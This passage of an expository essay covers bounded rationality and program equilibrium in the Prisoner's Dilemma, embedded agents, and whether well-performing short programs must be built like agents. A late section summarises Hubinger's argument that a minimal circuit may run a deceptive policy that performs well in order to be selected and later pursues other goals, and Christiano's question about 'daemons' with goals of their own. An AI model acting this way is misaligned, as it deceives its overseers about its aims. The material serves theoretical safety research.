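Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who maximise their own rewards both defect and get 1 each, when they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing just their own strategy.

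Playing $N$ rounds doesn't lead to cooperation if both players know $N$ and have no resource limits. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Too few states to count

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman showed that limits on the players can make cooperation rational. Neyman's players are finite automata. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the other player's latest move. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, needs two states, one for each action.

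Suppose both players use tit for tat for 100 rounds. Defecting early gains 1 but loses at least 1 in the next round, when the other player retaliates. The only profitable change is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the other player can no longer retaliate.

An automaton needs 100 states to do this. While the other player keeps cooperating, each state leads to a fixed next state, so an automaton that returns to an earlier state repeats the same actions from then on. An automaton with 99 states is back in an earlier state by round 100, and it cooperated in that state, so it cooperates again. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives the general rule that tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever the cap is at least 2 states and below $N$.

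Neyman's theorem also covers automata large enough to count to $N$. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the theorem for any whole number $k$. If the game is long enough and both automata are capped at between $N^{1/k}$ and $N^k$ states, some equilibrium has an average reward within $1/k$ of full cooperation.

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result to caps that grow with $N$ at any rate slower than exponential. Their equilibrium works by keeping the automata's states occupied, as Yue and Mengrui explain in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. Each player opens with a random sequence of $d$ moves, called a business card. After another $d$ rounds that even out the scores, the players cooperate, but they must periodically play a sequence that combines both cards. If one player gets it wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game.

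To pass these checks, an automaton needs separate states for each card it might have received. Suppose the cap is 100,000 states, the game has 1,000 rounds and a card has 10 moves. There are 1,024 possible cards, which leaves about 98 states for each. That is enough for a repeating loop of cooperation and checks, but not enough to also count the 1,000 rounds.

A cap can also be too large to have any effect. With $2^N - 1$ states (about a billion for 30 rounds), an automaton can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the other player might have made, so it can carry out any strategy, like the full lookup table described earlier. In every equilibrium, both players then defect in every round.

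Neyman's survey also covers how much a player gains from having the larger automaton. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A deterministic automaton that plays a fixed sequence must eventually repeat it, so a large enough opponent can learn the cycle and win every later round. But Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the larger automaton has almost no lasting advantage unless its number of states is exponential in the smaller one's. The player with the smaller automaton can choose a long cycle at random, and the opponent then needs roughly $2^n$ states to exploit an $n$-state automaton, or about a trillion states when $n$ is 40.

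None of these theorems makes cooperation the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two automata that always defect are still in equilibrium, because cooperating with an opponent that always defects only lowers a player's payoff.

### A million states or twenty bits

An automaton needs a million states to defect only in round 1,000,000, but a program needs just a short counting loop and the number itself. The number takes 20 bits, or fewer if it has a shorter description such as $10^6$. A cap of a few hundred bits would therefore allow a program that defects only in the last round of a game of any practical length, and tit for tat would no longer be an equilibrium.

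A cap on an automaton's number of states limits its working memory, because its state includes everything it remembers. A million states correspond to about 20 bits of working memory. A cap on program length leaves working memory unlimited.

Some theorems show that limits on program length can also sustain cooperation. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, report that Megiddo and Wigderson proved one in 1986 under an extra hypothesis. In 2005 Lacôte showed that players can sustain cooperation exactly when the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy is well below the number of rounds. A 1,000-bit program can count to a million, so a cap on program length can't work just by making the last round hard to identify.

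*On Kolmogorov complexity and the costs of carrying out strategies* proposes a general measure of a strategy's complexity that includes many others as special cases. This makes the models easier to compare, but a modeller still has to decide whether to limit the players' memory or their program length.

### When every state has a price

A slight preference for automata with fewer states can destroy the cooperation that a cap on states makes possible. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies an infinitely repeated game in which each player maximizes average reward and breaks ties by choosing the automaton with the fewest states.

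Two tit-for-tat automata are then no longer in equilibrium. They cooperate forever and never enter their defecting states, so each player can simplify its automaton by dropping that state. But an automaton that can only cooperate gives the other player a reason to defect. A threat can therefore be part of an equilibrium only if the automaton also uses the states that carry it out in ordinary play. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that decay without regular use.

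Rubinstein also requires that no player wants to switch automata at any later stage of the game. Under this condition, both players always change their actions at the same time, and full cooperation is impossible. They can both defect throughout, or take turns defecting while the other cooperates. In Rubinstein's version, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Taking equal turns gives each player an average of 1, half the payoff from full cooperation.

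The result depends heavily on Rubinstein's extra condition. Suppose each automaton starts by defecting, cooperates once the other has also defected, and returns to defecting if the other stops cooperating. Both automata use their defecting states in the first round, so neither player can remove that state before play starts without losing the cooperation. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate from the second round on. Rubinstein's condition excludes it because the defecting state is redundant after the first round.

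Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein extended the analysis to other repeated games in 1988. According to *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014), they showed that players with these preferences can reach only some of the average rewards that are both possible and acceptable to everyone. Hernández and Solan recover the full set by deducting a penalty for memory from each player's reward and letting players randomise over automata. The restriction therefore depends on how the model penalises memory.

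### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, replace automata with Turing machines and let almost any kind of complexity affect the players' utility. Each player chooses a machine, which receives the player's private information and outputs an action. Player $i$'s utility is

$$u_i(\vec{t}, \vec{a}, \vec{c})$$

where $\vec{t}$ lists the private information, $\vec{a}$ the actions, and $\vec{c}$ the complexity of every player's machine on its input. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length, or the trouble of replacing a familiar program with a new one. A player's utility can also depend on the other machines' complexity, for example if the player only wants to be faster than a rival.

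In ordinary game theory, every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. Halpern and Pass show that a game may have no equilibrium if randomising reduces a player's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Now suppose that 2 is deducted from a player's payoff if their program randomises and 1 if it doesn't. Whatever the opponent's strategy, some fixed action does at least as well on average as randomising before these deductions, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player will randomise. But when both choose fixed actions, at least one can gain by switching to the action that beats the other's.

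A limit on free computing time has the same effect. A program that tosses a fair coin at most $T$ times chooses each action with a probability that is a multiple of $1/2^T$, so it can't choose any action with probability exactly one third. If the first 10,000 steps are free and later ones are not, there is again no equilibrium.

But the program can come very close. It can toss the coin twice, play rock on heads-heads, paper on heads-tails and scissors on tails-heads, and start over on tails-tails. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that it still hasn't chosen is $2^{-10{,}000}$. If it then plays rock, the opponent can gain very little by exploiting this. So an approximate equilibrium exists, in which no player can gain more than some small $\varepsilon$ by changing programs.

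Halpern and Pass give two sets of conditions that restore an exact equilibrium. In the first, computation doesn't lower a player's reward, the game's probabilities and rewards are computable, and there are finitely many possible actions and pieces of private information. In the second, computation may lower a player's reward but randomising doesn't, and players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs. Choosing among these programs is then an ordinary finite game, so it has an equilibrium in randomised choices. Limiting programs to $l$ bits and $t$ steps leaves a finite set of this kind.

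Halpern and Pass argue that the equilibria of Neyman, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, which rely on large automata, use strategies too complicated to explain why people cooperate. Their own framework gives a simpler account. Each machine sees the other player's last move as an input, and they subtract a small amount $\alpha$ from a player's payoff for any memory the machine uses beyond that. Tit for tat then needs no further memory, but a machine that defects only in the last round must count rounds.

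In their version, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, and rewards in round $m$ count for $\delta^m$ of their face value. Tit for tat is an equilibrium if $N > 2$, $\delta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and

$$\alpha \ge 2\delta^N$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, a memory penalty of about 0.0103 is enough to sustain tit for tat over 50 rounds, but over 5 rounds the penalty has to be about 1.18. Rubinstein would count two states for tit for tat and let players drop one of them, so a penalty on memory can support the strategy or undermine it, depending on what counts as memory. Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If people then defect more near the end, keeping count was probably a burden.

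Halpern and Pass admit that a modeller can make any computable strategy optimal by penalizing all the others heavily enough, so an explanation of this kind is only as good as the independent evidence for the penalties. They also assume that players know which machine is best and incur no penalty for working it out.

That assumption can require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best reply to a polynomial-time strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be NP-complete. In their construction, the opponent treats the player's first $n$ moves as true-or-false values for a logical formula and cooperates afterwards only if those values satisfy it, so the player must find satisfying values to play well. For endless games with discounted rewards, *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) shows that some computable strategies have no computable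 best reply.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that reading the code makes commitments credible in a way that ordinary games don't allow. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that if each player has a fixed action in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, programs that always play those actions still form a program equilibrium. For example, two programs that always defect form one in the prisoner's dilemma.

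The simplest cooperative program checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own, cooperates if so, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate even in a single round, and if one player changes its program, the other player's copy defects. But even adding a harmless comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies a more flexible program called FairBot$_k$. It searches all proofs of at most $k$ characters, cooperates if one proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot$_k$ never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

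FairBot$_k$ cooperates with its own copy once $k$ is large enough. This is surprising because each program seems to need a proof of the other's cooperation before it can cooperate itself, which suggests that both proof searches will fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true", it can prove $p$. Let $\Box_n\, p$ mean that $p$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Critch's theorem concerns a statement $p(k)$ about a number $k$ and a proof budget $f(k)$. If the system proves

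$$\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k) \quad \text{for all } k$$

then it also proves $p(k)$ for all $k$ above some threshold $\hat{k}$, provided that

$$f(k) \succ \mathcal{E}(O(\log k))$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to prove that the proof exists. The condition is that $f(k)$ grows faster than $\mathcal{E}$ applied to any fixed multiple of $\log k$.

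For FairBot, $p(k)$ is the statement that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with its copy, and $f(k) = k$. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Construct a self-referring sentence $\psi(k)$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$". The length $g(k)$ grows faster than $\log k$, but slowly enough that $\mathcal{E}(g(k))$ still grows more slowly than $f(k)$.
2. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has such a proof. The system can then prove that this proof exists, and combining the two gives a proof of $p(k)$. For large $k$, the combined proof fits within $f(k)$ characters, so FairBot finds it and cooperates.
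3. The system has now proved that if $\psi(k)$ has a short proof, then $p(k)$ is true. But this is what $\psi(k)$ states, so the system has proved $\psi(k)$.
4. Apart from writing down the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ digits, this proof has a fixed length. For large $k$ it is shorter than $g(k)$, so $\psi(k)$ does have a short proof, and FairBot cooperates.

Critch expects $\mathcal{E}$ to be roughly linear in proof systems designed for easy checking. In that case, any budget that grows faster than $\log k$ is enough. Even if $\mathcal{E}(n)$ were $n^3$, $(\log k)^3$ would grow far more slowly than FairBot's budget of $k$. The condition would fail if $\mathcal{E}$ were exponential.

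The two programs don't have to be copies. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate, for large enough parameters, if each is guaranteed to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each must allow extra proof length $G(\ell)$ for an opponent of length $\ell$, with

$$G(\ell) > 6f(2^\ell)$$

for some $f$ that meets the condition above and grows more slowly than $k$. If $\mathcal{E}$ is linear, $f(k) = (\log_2 k)^2$ qualifies, so an allowance slightly above $6\ell^2$ is enough. For an opponent of length 1,000, that is about six million characters.

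These programs always halt, but they are impractical because even with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are more than $10^{1000}$ texts of up to 1,000 characters to check. The theorem also gives no value for $\hat{k}$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, including whether it grows polynomially with program length. It also refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", which suggests that the original proof needed correction.

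FairBot can also miss a higher payoff. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when defecting would earn 3. PrudentBot, an earlier design with unlimited proof search, defects against that program and still cooperates with FairBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) raises the question of whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists.

Agents can also cooperate by simulating each other, which takes less computation than searching for proofs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) credits Caspar Oesterheld with showing in 2019 that simulation can make cooperation similarly robust. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two copies of the program play each other, they start a chain of simulations that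 ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that move. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the chain has an average of 20 links.

Analysing arbitrary programs has proved much harder. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, program analysis was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent.

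### An agent that can model its equals

A player who can't read the opponent's program has to learn how the opponent behaves. A Bayesian agent does this by giving weight to every model in some class and updating the weights as it observes play. Its predictions converge to the truth if the class contains the true model, a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth in 1993.

The condition is hard to meet when the opponent is an agent of the same kind. Hutter's mixture contains models that take at most $t$ steps, but running the mixture takes about $2^l$ times as long, so it may contain no model of an opponent that uses the same mixture. AIXI has the same problem. It considers all computable environments but is not computable itself, so it does not consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

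Adding more powerful models doesn't close the gap, because planning with the larger class requires a more powerful agent. Perfect mutual prediction is also impossible in some games, such as matching pennies, where only one player can win each round but two players who predicted each other's moves with certainty would both win. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the task as finding consistent beliefs under which every player assigns positive probability to the others' optimal strategies.

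Reflective oracles solve this problem by allowing some answers to be random. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

The diagonal argument would normally rule out such an oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then always outputs 0, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer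 randomly.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this to build a class of environments whose probabilities a program can compute with a reflective oracle. A program with the same oracle can also compute the best policy for a Bayesian agent whose prior covers this class. The class therefore includes environments that contain other such agents, so each agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives nonzero probability to the environment those agents actually create.

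No computable program can serve as a reflective oracle, because another program could then calculate how likely the oracle was to answer yes and reliably do the opposite. But some reflective oracles are limit computable, which puts them at level $\Delta_2$ on the scale used earlier for AIXI. The 2025 paper extends the construction to more than two kinds of observation and action, and to an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

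Meulemans and colleagues build on both results in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. It then expects $2q$ from cooperating and

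$$q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$$

from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above three quarters. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always expects 1 more from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the behaviour of agents with a grain of truth converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a small error $\varepsilon$. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs about the world, including how its choices relate to those of others. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents with a grain of truth over a class containing every computable universe. They also prove that a simplicity weighting always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions.

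This doesn't guarantee cooperation. The link between an agent's choice and another's may be real but too weak to bring $q$ above three quarters. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may also be wrong. If each agent expects the other to defect whatever it does, both will defect, and nothing they observe will contradict that expectation.

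## Must a short program that performs well be built like an agent?

Reflective AIXI and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues contain models of the world because their designers put them there. A designer who only searches for the highest-scoring program within a limit might find one with no recognisable parts. In his research programme, *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth asks whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture. If it does, the best short programs should contain a world model, a planning process and some representation of their values.

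### The agent structure problem

Wentworth set out the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after the researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and its proof. The desired theorem would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder.

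A search process in this sense is a subsystem that receives a goal, returns a plan, and exchanges no other information with the rest of the system. It need not try actions one by one. The world model is a separate subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Two programs with the same policy can therefore differ in structure, and Wentworth gives no credit for a proof that a system behaves as if it had these parts.

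Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* turns the question into a filter on programs. We run every program in some class in every environment in another class for $T$ steps. We keep the programs whose overall performance is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, then discard those longer than $l$ bits to exclude lookup tables. We measure performance against the ideal because only finitely many action sequences are possible in $T$ steps, so a required score that kept rising would eventually exclude every program.

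Suppose we could also give each program $p$ a degree of agent structure $S(p)$, equal to 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a table. Altair hopes for a function $f$ such that every program left after the filtering satisfies

$$S(p) \ge f(l, T, \varepsilon)$$

where $f$ approaches 1 as the running time grows, the shortfall shrinks and the length cap tightens. Anyone who knew the size of a machine learning model, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

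The inequality is trivially true if $f$ is always 0, so the substantive claim is the one about the limit. Altair calls the statement "still not a conjecture", because most of its terms, including $S$, are not yet defined. The limit might depend on the order in which the three quantities change. There might also be programs that perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

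### How low can the cap go?

If the length limit $l$ is too low, no program within it performs well and the filter leaves nothing to study, but if $l$ is too high, lookup tables pass the filter again. Altair proposes keeping $l$ at or above the length of some program that is an agent, so that at least one agent always passes. But then we must define an agent before we can state the theorem, and the theorem was supposed to provide a good definition of agent structure, among other things.

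Full tables are the easier part of the problem, because running the programs for a little longer rules them out even when the cap is large. In the earlier example with two observations and two actions, raising the cap from a million bits to a billion extends the longest full table only from 18 steps to 28.

Partial tables are harder to exclude. Harwood's bound allows a program that stores good actions for the most common situations and follows a rule of thumb in the rest.

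The right length cap also depends on how much running time we allow. A brute-force planner can be written in few instructions, so with unlimited time the cap could be very low. A planner fast enough to run on a real computer may need a much longer program, and raising the cap to allow it also allows more programs that aren't agents.

### Loops in a finite automaton

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, proves a modest theorem that infers something about structure from behaviour. It rules out finite lookup tables by using environments that keep growing until any such table runs out of rows, rather than by capping length. This is another filter that Altair had suggested.

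Each environment in the sequence contains all the states and transitions of the one before, plus a layer of new states around them. Transitions can lead inwards from the new layer but never outwards into it. Each environment also has a finite set of goals, which includes all the earlier ones. A policy's performance in environment $n$ is the sum of its chances of success over every pair of starting state $s$ and goal $g$:

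$$P_n(\pi) = \sum_{(s,g)} \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } g \text{ from } s)$$

One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows at a faster rate as $n$ increases.

A finite automaton carries out each policy by reading the starting state, the goal and the history so far as one string of symbols, then taking the action assigned to the state it ends in. A lookup table here lists actions for finitely many inputs and uses a default action $d$ for all others.

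The finitely many rows of a table can mention only finitely many pairs of starting state and goal. Let $C$ be the number of such pairs. Every input during a run includes the starting state and the goal, so if the run begins with any other pair, no row ever applies. The policy then takes the default action at every step and succeeds exactly as often as a policy that always takes it. Therefore

$$P_n(\text{table}) \le C + P_n(\text{always } d)$$

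A table with a billion rows may gain a large lead over a single repeated action at first, but that lead can never exceed a fixed number.

A policy that is more robust than every single repeated action is therefore not a table. It must take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each, since otherwise a finite list and a default would describe it completely. An automaton has finitely many states, so it can handle infinitely many inputs only by going round a cycle. By the theorem, the automaton has at least two distinct cycles, one for each of the two actions. These can share states, so a single loop through states with different actions is enough.

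A very simple policy can meet the theorem's condition. Suppose a corridor has numbered rooms, the goal is always to reach room 0, and environment $n$ lets the agent start in any room from 1 to $n$. In odd-numbered rooms, moving left takes the agent one room closer to room 0 and moving right does nothing. In even-numbered rooms, these effects are swapped. Always moving left succeeds only from room 1, and always moving right never succeeds. Alternating between left and right succeeds from all $n$ rooms, because a wrong first move has no effect. This alternating policy meets the condition with two states and a loop, although it ignores every observation, has no model of the corridor and does no planning.

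The theorem's condition is stricter than its proof requires. Suppose always moving left succeeds from half the rooms and another policy succeeds from all of them. Both success counts grow in proportion to $n$, so neither policy counts as more robust. But the second policy's lead still grows without limit, and no table that defaults to moving left could match it.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* presents the loops as a sign that a policy exploits some pattern shared by many inputs, which points only "vaguely in the direction of agent structure". A similar result holds for pushdown automata (finite automata with a stack for memory), and the post proposes extending it to Turing machines. A theorem about general programs would have to be about some feature other than loops, because even a program that scans a table for the right row contains a loop.

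### Measuring agency in bits

Altair's limit requires a numerical measure of agent structure, and description length offers several candidates. One is $K(p \mid A)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a fixed reference agent program $A$ into $p$. This length is small when $p$ differs from $A$ in only a few details. But it is also small when $p$ always takes the first action, because a few bits are enough to describe that program without using $A$.

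Subtracting the distance from the program's complexity removes this problem. The difference, $K(p) - K(p \mid A)$, is the number of bits of $p$ that $A$ supplies, which is tiny if $p$ is very simple. But this measure doesn't distinguish an agent from its lookup table. "Run $A$ on every observation sequence and store the results" is a short instruction, so the 30-step table of $A$'s actions takes only a few bits to describe given $A$. The measure detects shared information, whether or not the two programs have similar parts. Limiting the time allowed for computing one program from the other would help, since the table has over two billion entries.

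Another approach treats a goal as a short description of behaviour. If a robot finds the exit in mazes of every size, "reach the exit" and a planning method describe what it does far more briefly than a list of its moves. A random table has no such summary. But a short description isn't enough for agency, since the program that always takes the first action has one too. The description can also have little to do with how the running program works. Suppose 50 kilobytes of code train a chess network that fills a gigabyte. A program could repeat the training and then play, so the network's policy has a description of about 50 kilobytes, but the network doesn't contain the training code.

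Vanessa Kosoy's measure, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), requires both a short goal and behaviour that serves it unusually well. Let $U$ be a computable utility function and $M$ a universal machine, whose short programs receive more weight as hypotheses about the environment. The agency of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,M}\Big[\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U, M)\Big]$$

where the minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by the standard of $U$ and $M$. A variant replaces this minimum with $-\log_2$ of the chance that a randomly drawn program, with short programs more likely, does at least as well.

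Suppose a goal and a machine take 300 bits to describe together, and the shortest program that serves that goal as well as $\pi$ does is 1,000 bits long. This interpretation gives $\pi$ a score of 1,000 − 300 = 700 bits. The policy that always takes the first action has a negligible score, because a program of only a few bits can match it on any goal.

The subtraction also deals with a standard objection to inferring goals from behaviour. Any policy is optimal for the utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, and Kosoy cites an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone therefore can't reveal a utility function. But describing this contrived function takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the function's score is near zero. A high score may not identify a single goal, however. Kosoy conjectured that AIXI's policy, given its prior, nearly determines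 its utility function, but later added that this is false as stated.

AIXI's score is infinite because no computable policy performs as well. A computable policy's score is at most its complexity plus a constant, and changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no comparable guarantee.

A cap of $l$ bits therefore also limits Kosoy's measure to about $l$. Under that measure, a tighter cap lowers the maximum agency any program can have, whereas Altair hopes it will raise the minimum agent structure a good program can have. Both can be true because Kosoy scores policies, so a planner and a lookup table that take the same actions get the same score. Kosoy's measure could make the premise of the agent structure problem precise, but making the conclusion precise requires a measure that depends on the program's internal structure.

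### Short programs with no plan

Altair gives a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. If the environments are all mazes without loops, a very short program that keeps to the left wall always gets out, even though it has no map or plan. Any length cap that excludes this program also excludes every longer agent.

A more varied set of environments can force a program to have some agent structure. In a maze with loops, a program that follows a wall will circle forever if the target is next to a wall that isn't connected to the one it is following. A program that marks each junction it visits can solve these mazes too, and its marks amount to a crude map. But this gives us no reason to expect that widening the set of environments will always force a program to add more agent structure.

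Readers of Wentworth's post suggested a virus that spreads through a population and makes everyone cough, and a script that waits a day and then takes over computers through a flaw in their operating system. Both affect distant parts of the world without modelling them. Another reader replied that neither does so robustly, since people develop immunity and programmers fix the flaw, while an agent would look for another way in. This reply is fair, but it works only if robustness is required. The length cap does not exclude either example, since both can be short.

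A harder case is a planner that doesn't separate modelling from planning. One reader described a program that starts with some plan and repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models at random. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then moves the plan slightly in the direction that would be better under that model, by an amount that depends on the score. Suppose the plan is a single number, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. If the best value is 10 under models with 80% of the weight and 0 under the rest, the plan settles near 8. A planner with explicit beliefs would choose the same value, but this program never stores its overall beliefs.

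The tangled program is a short loop, so a length cap is unlikely to exclude it. But it generally takes more computation than forming the beliefs once and planning with them. The reader thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must separate forming beliefs from planning.

Another example in the same discussion also suggests that time matters more than length. A computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that did best and makes more like them. It is hard to identify a world model in this process. To speed it up, the computer could train a predictor on video from the robots and search for designs that the predictor rates highly. The computer would then have an obvious world model and planning process, both acquired to save time.

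### Programs that search for programs

A short program may also find another program and run it, as AIXItl does. The length cap applies only to the program the designer wrote. A 1,000-bit search program with enough working memory could construct and run a million-bit program, which might be an agent, a heuristic or a table. We can then infer little from the search program's length about how the program that chooses the actions works.

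In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano raises a related question about Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. He asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so happens to serve those goals. Limiting the number of gates restricts both storage and computation, because stored answers and calculations both take up gates.

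Christiano suspected that a short program that performs well need not be built like an agent. A daemon has to work out whether it should solve the problem well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just solve it. The natural proof would give a procedure for removing the unnecessary reasoning from any daemon. But cryptography may make it possible to scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can find its parts. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the argument would have to prove that it exists without showing how to find it.

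Evan Hubinger argued the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose the smallest circuit with a given average score on some set of tasks works by searching for a good policy and running it. Suppose also that on one task the search finds a deceptive policy, which performs well in order to be selected but may later pursue something else. We can merge the tasks into one by choosing a task at random at the start and keeping the agent in it. The expected score on the merged task is the average score on the original tasks, so the same circuit is still the smallest, and it runs the deceptive policy when that task comes up. The size limit keeps the search procedure small, but doesn't require it to look for the smallest policy.

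A table of policies would be smaller than a learning circuit if there were only a few tasks. If each stored policy took 1,000 gates and the learning circuit took a million, the table would be larger once there were more than a thousand tasks.

One commenter observed that the proof uses no fact about deception or search, and would work for any property of what the circuit does. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has a property on one of them, the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the smallest circuit searches at all.

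Another commenter doubted this, because we use learning when we don't know how to write down good rules, and the most efficient program would already have the rules built in. Hubinger replied that some families of tasks are too large for that. For example, it is hard to do better than following the slope downhill when looking for the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. This makes it plausible that an efficient program would search for some answers, but following a slope is much simpler than searching for a policy that has goals.

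### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The most developed results place no limit on program length. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an approximate model of the world can be extracted from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent.

The agent's world has finitely many states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as capable if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

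Suppose we want to estimate the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. We give the agent the goal of correctly predicting whether, in the next 100 attempts, $a$ will lead to $s'$ at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these predictions. We then repeat this for different values of $k$. A capable agent switches its prediction near the value of $k$ at which the two outcomes are equally likely, so if it switches at $k = 30$, the probability is about 0.3.

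If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.053 if the agent can handle goals of depth 201, and at most about 0.0053 if it can handle depth 20,001. Rare transitions can still have large relative errors, so a capable agent may know little about unlikely events.

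Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method on an agent in a random world of 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. By contrast, they prove that no one can learn anything about a transition probability from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes, because such an agent can act optimally whatever the probability is.

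Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a model of its world. They are right that the agent's policy must contain this information, but that doesn't settle how the agent works. Their method extracts the model from the agent's answers alone, so a giant table with the same answers would yield the same model. They accept that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The theorem earns no credit by Wentworth's standard, both because it is about behaviour and because it assumes a world with no hidden states.

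*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to worlds they see only in part. Randomising agents must have $\delta$ below one half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would win half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, so it would qualify at $\delta = 1/2$ even though its choices would reveal nothing. The extended theorem also requires competence on far fewer goals, since their number grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially.

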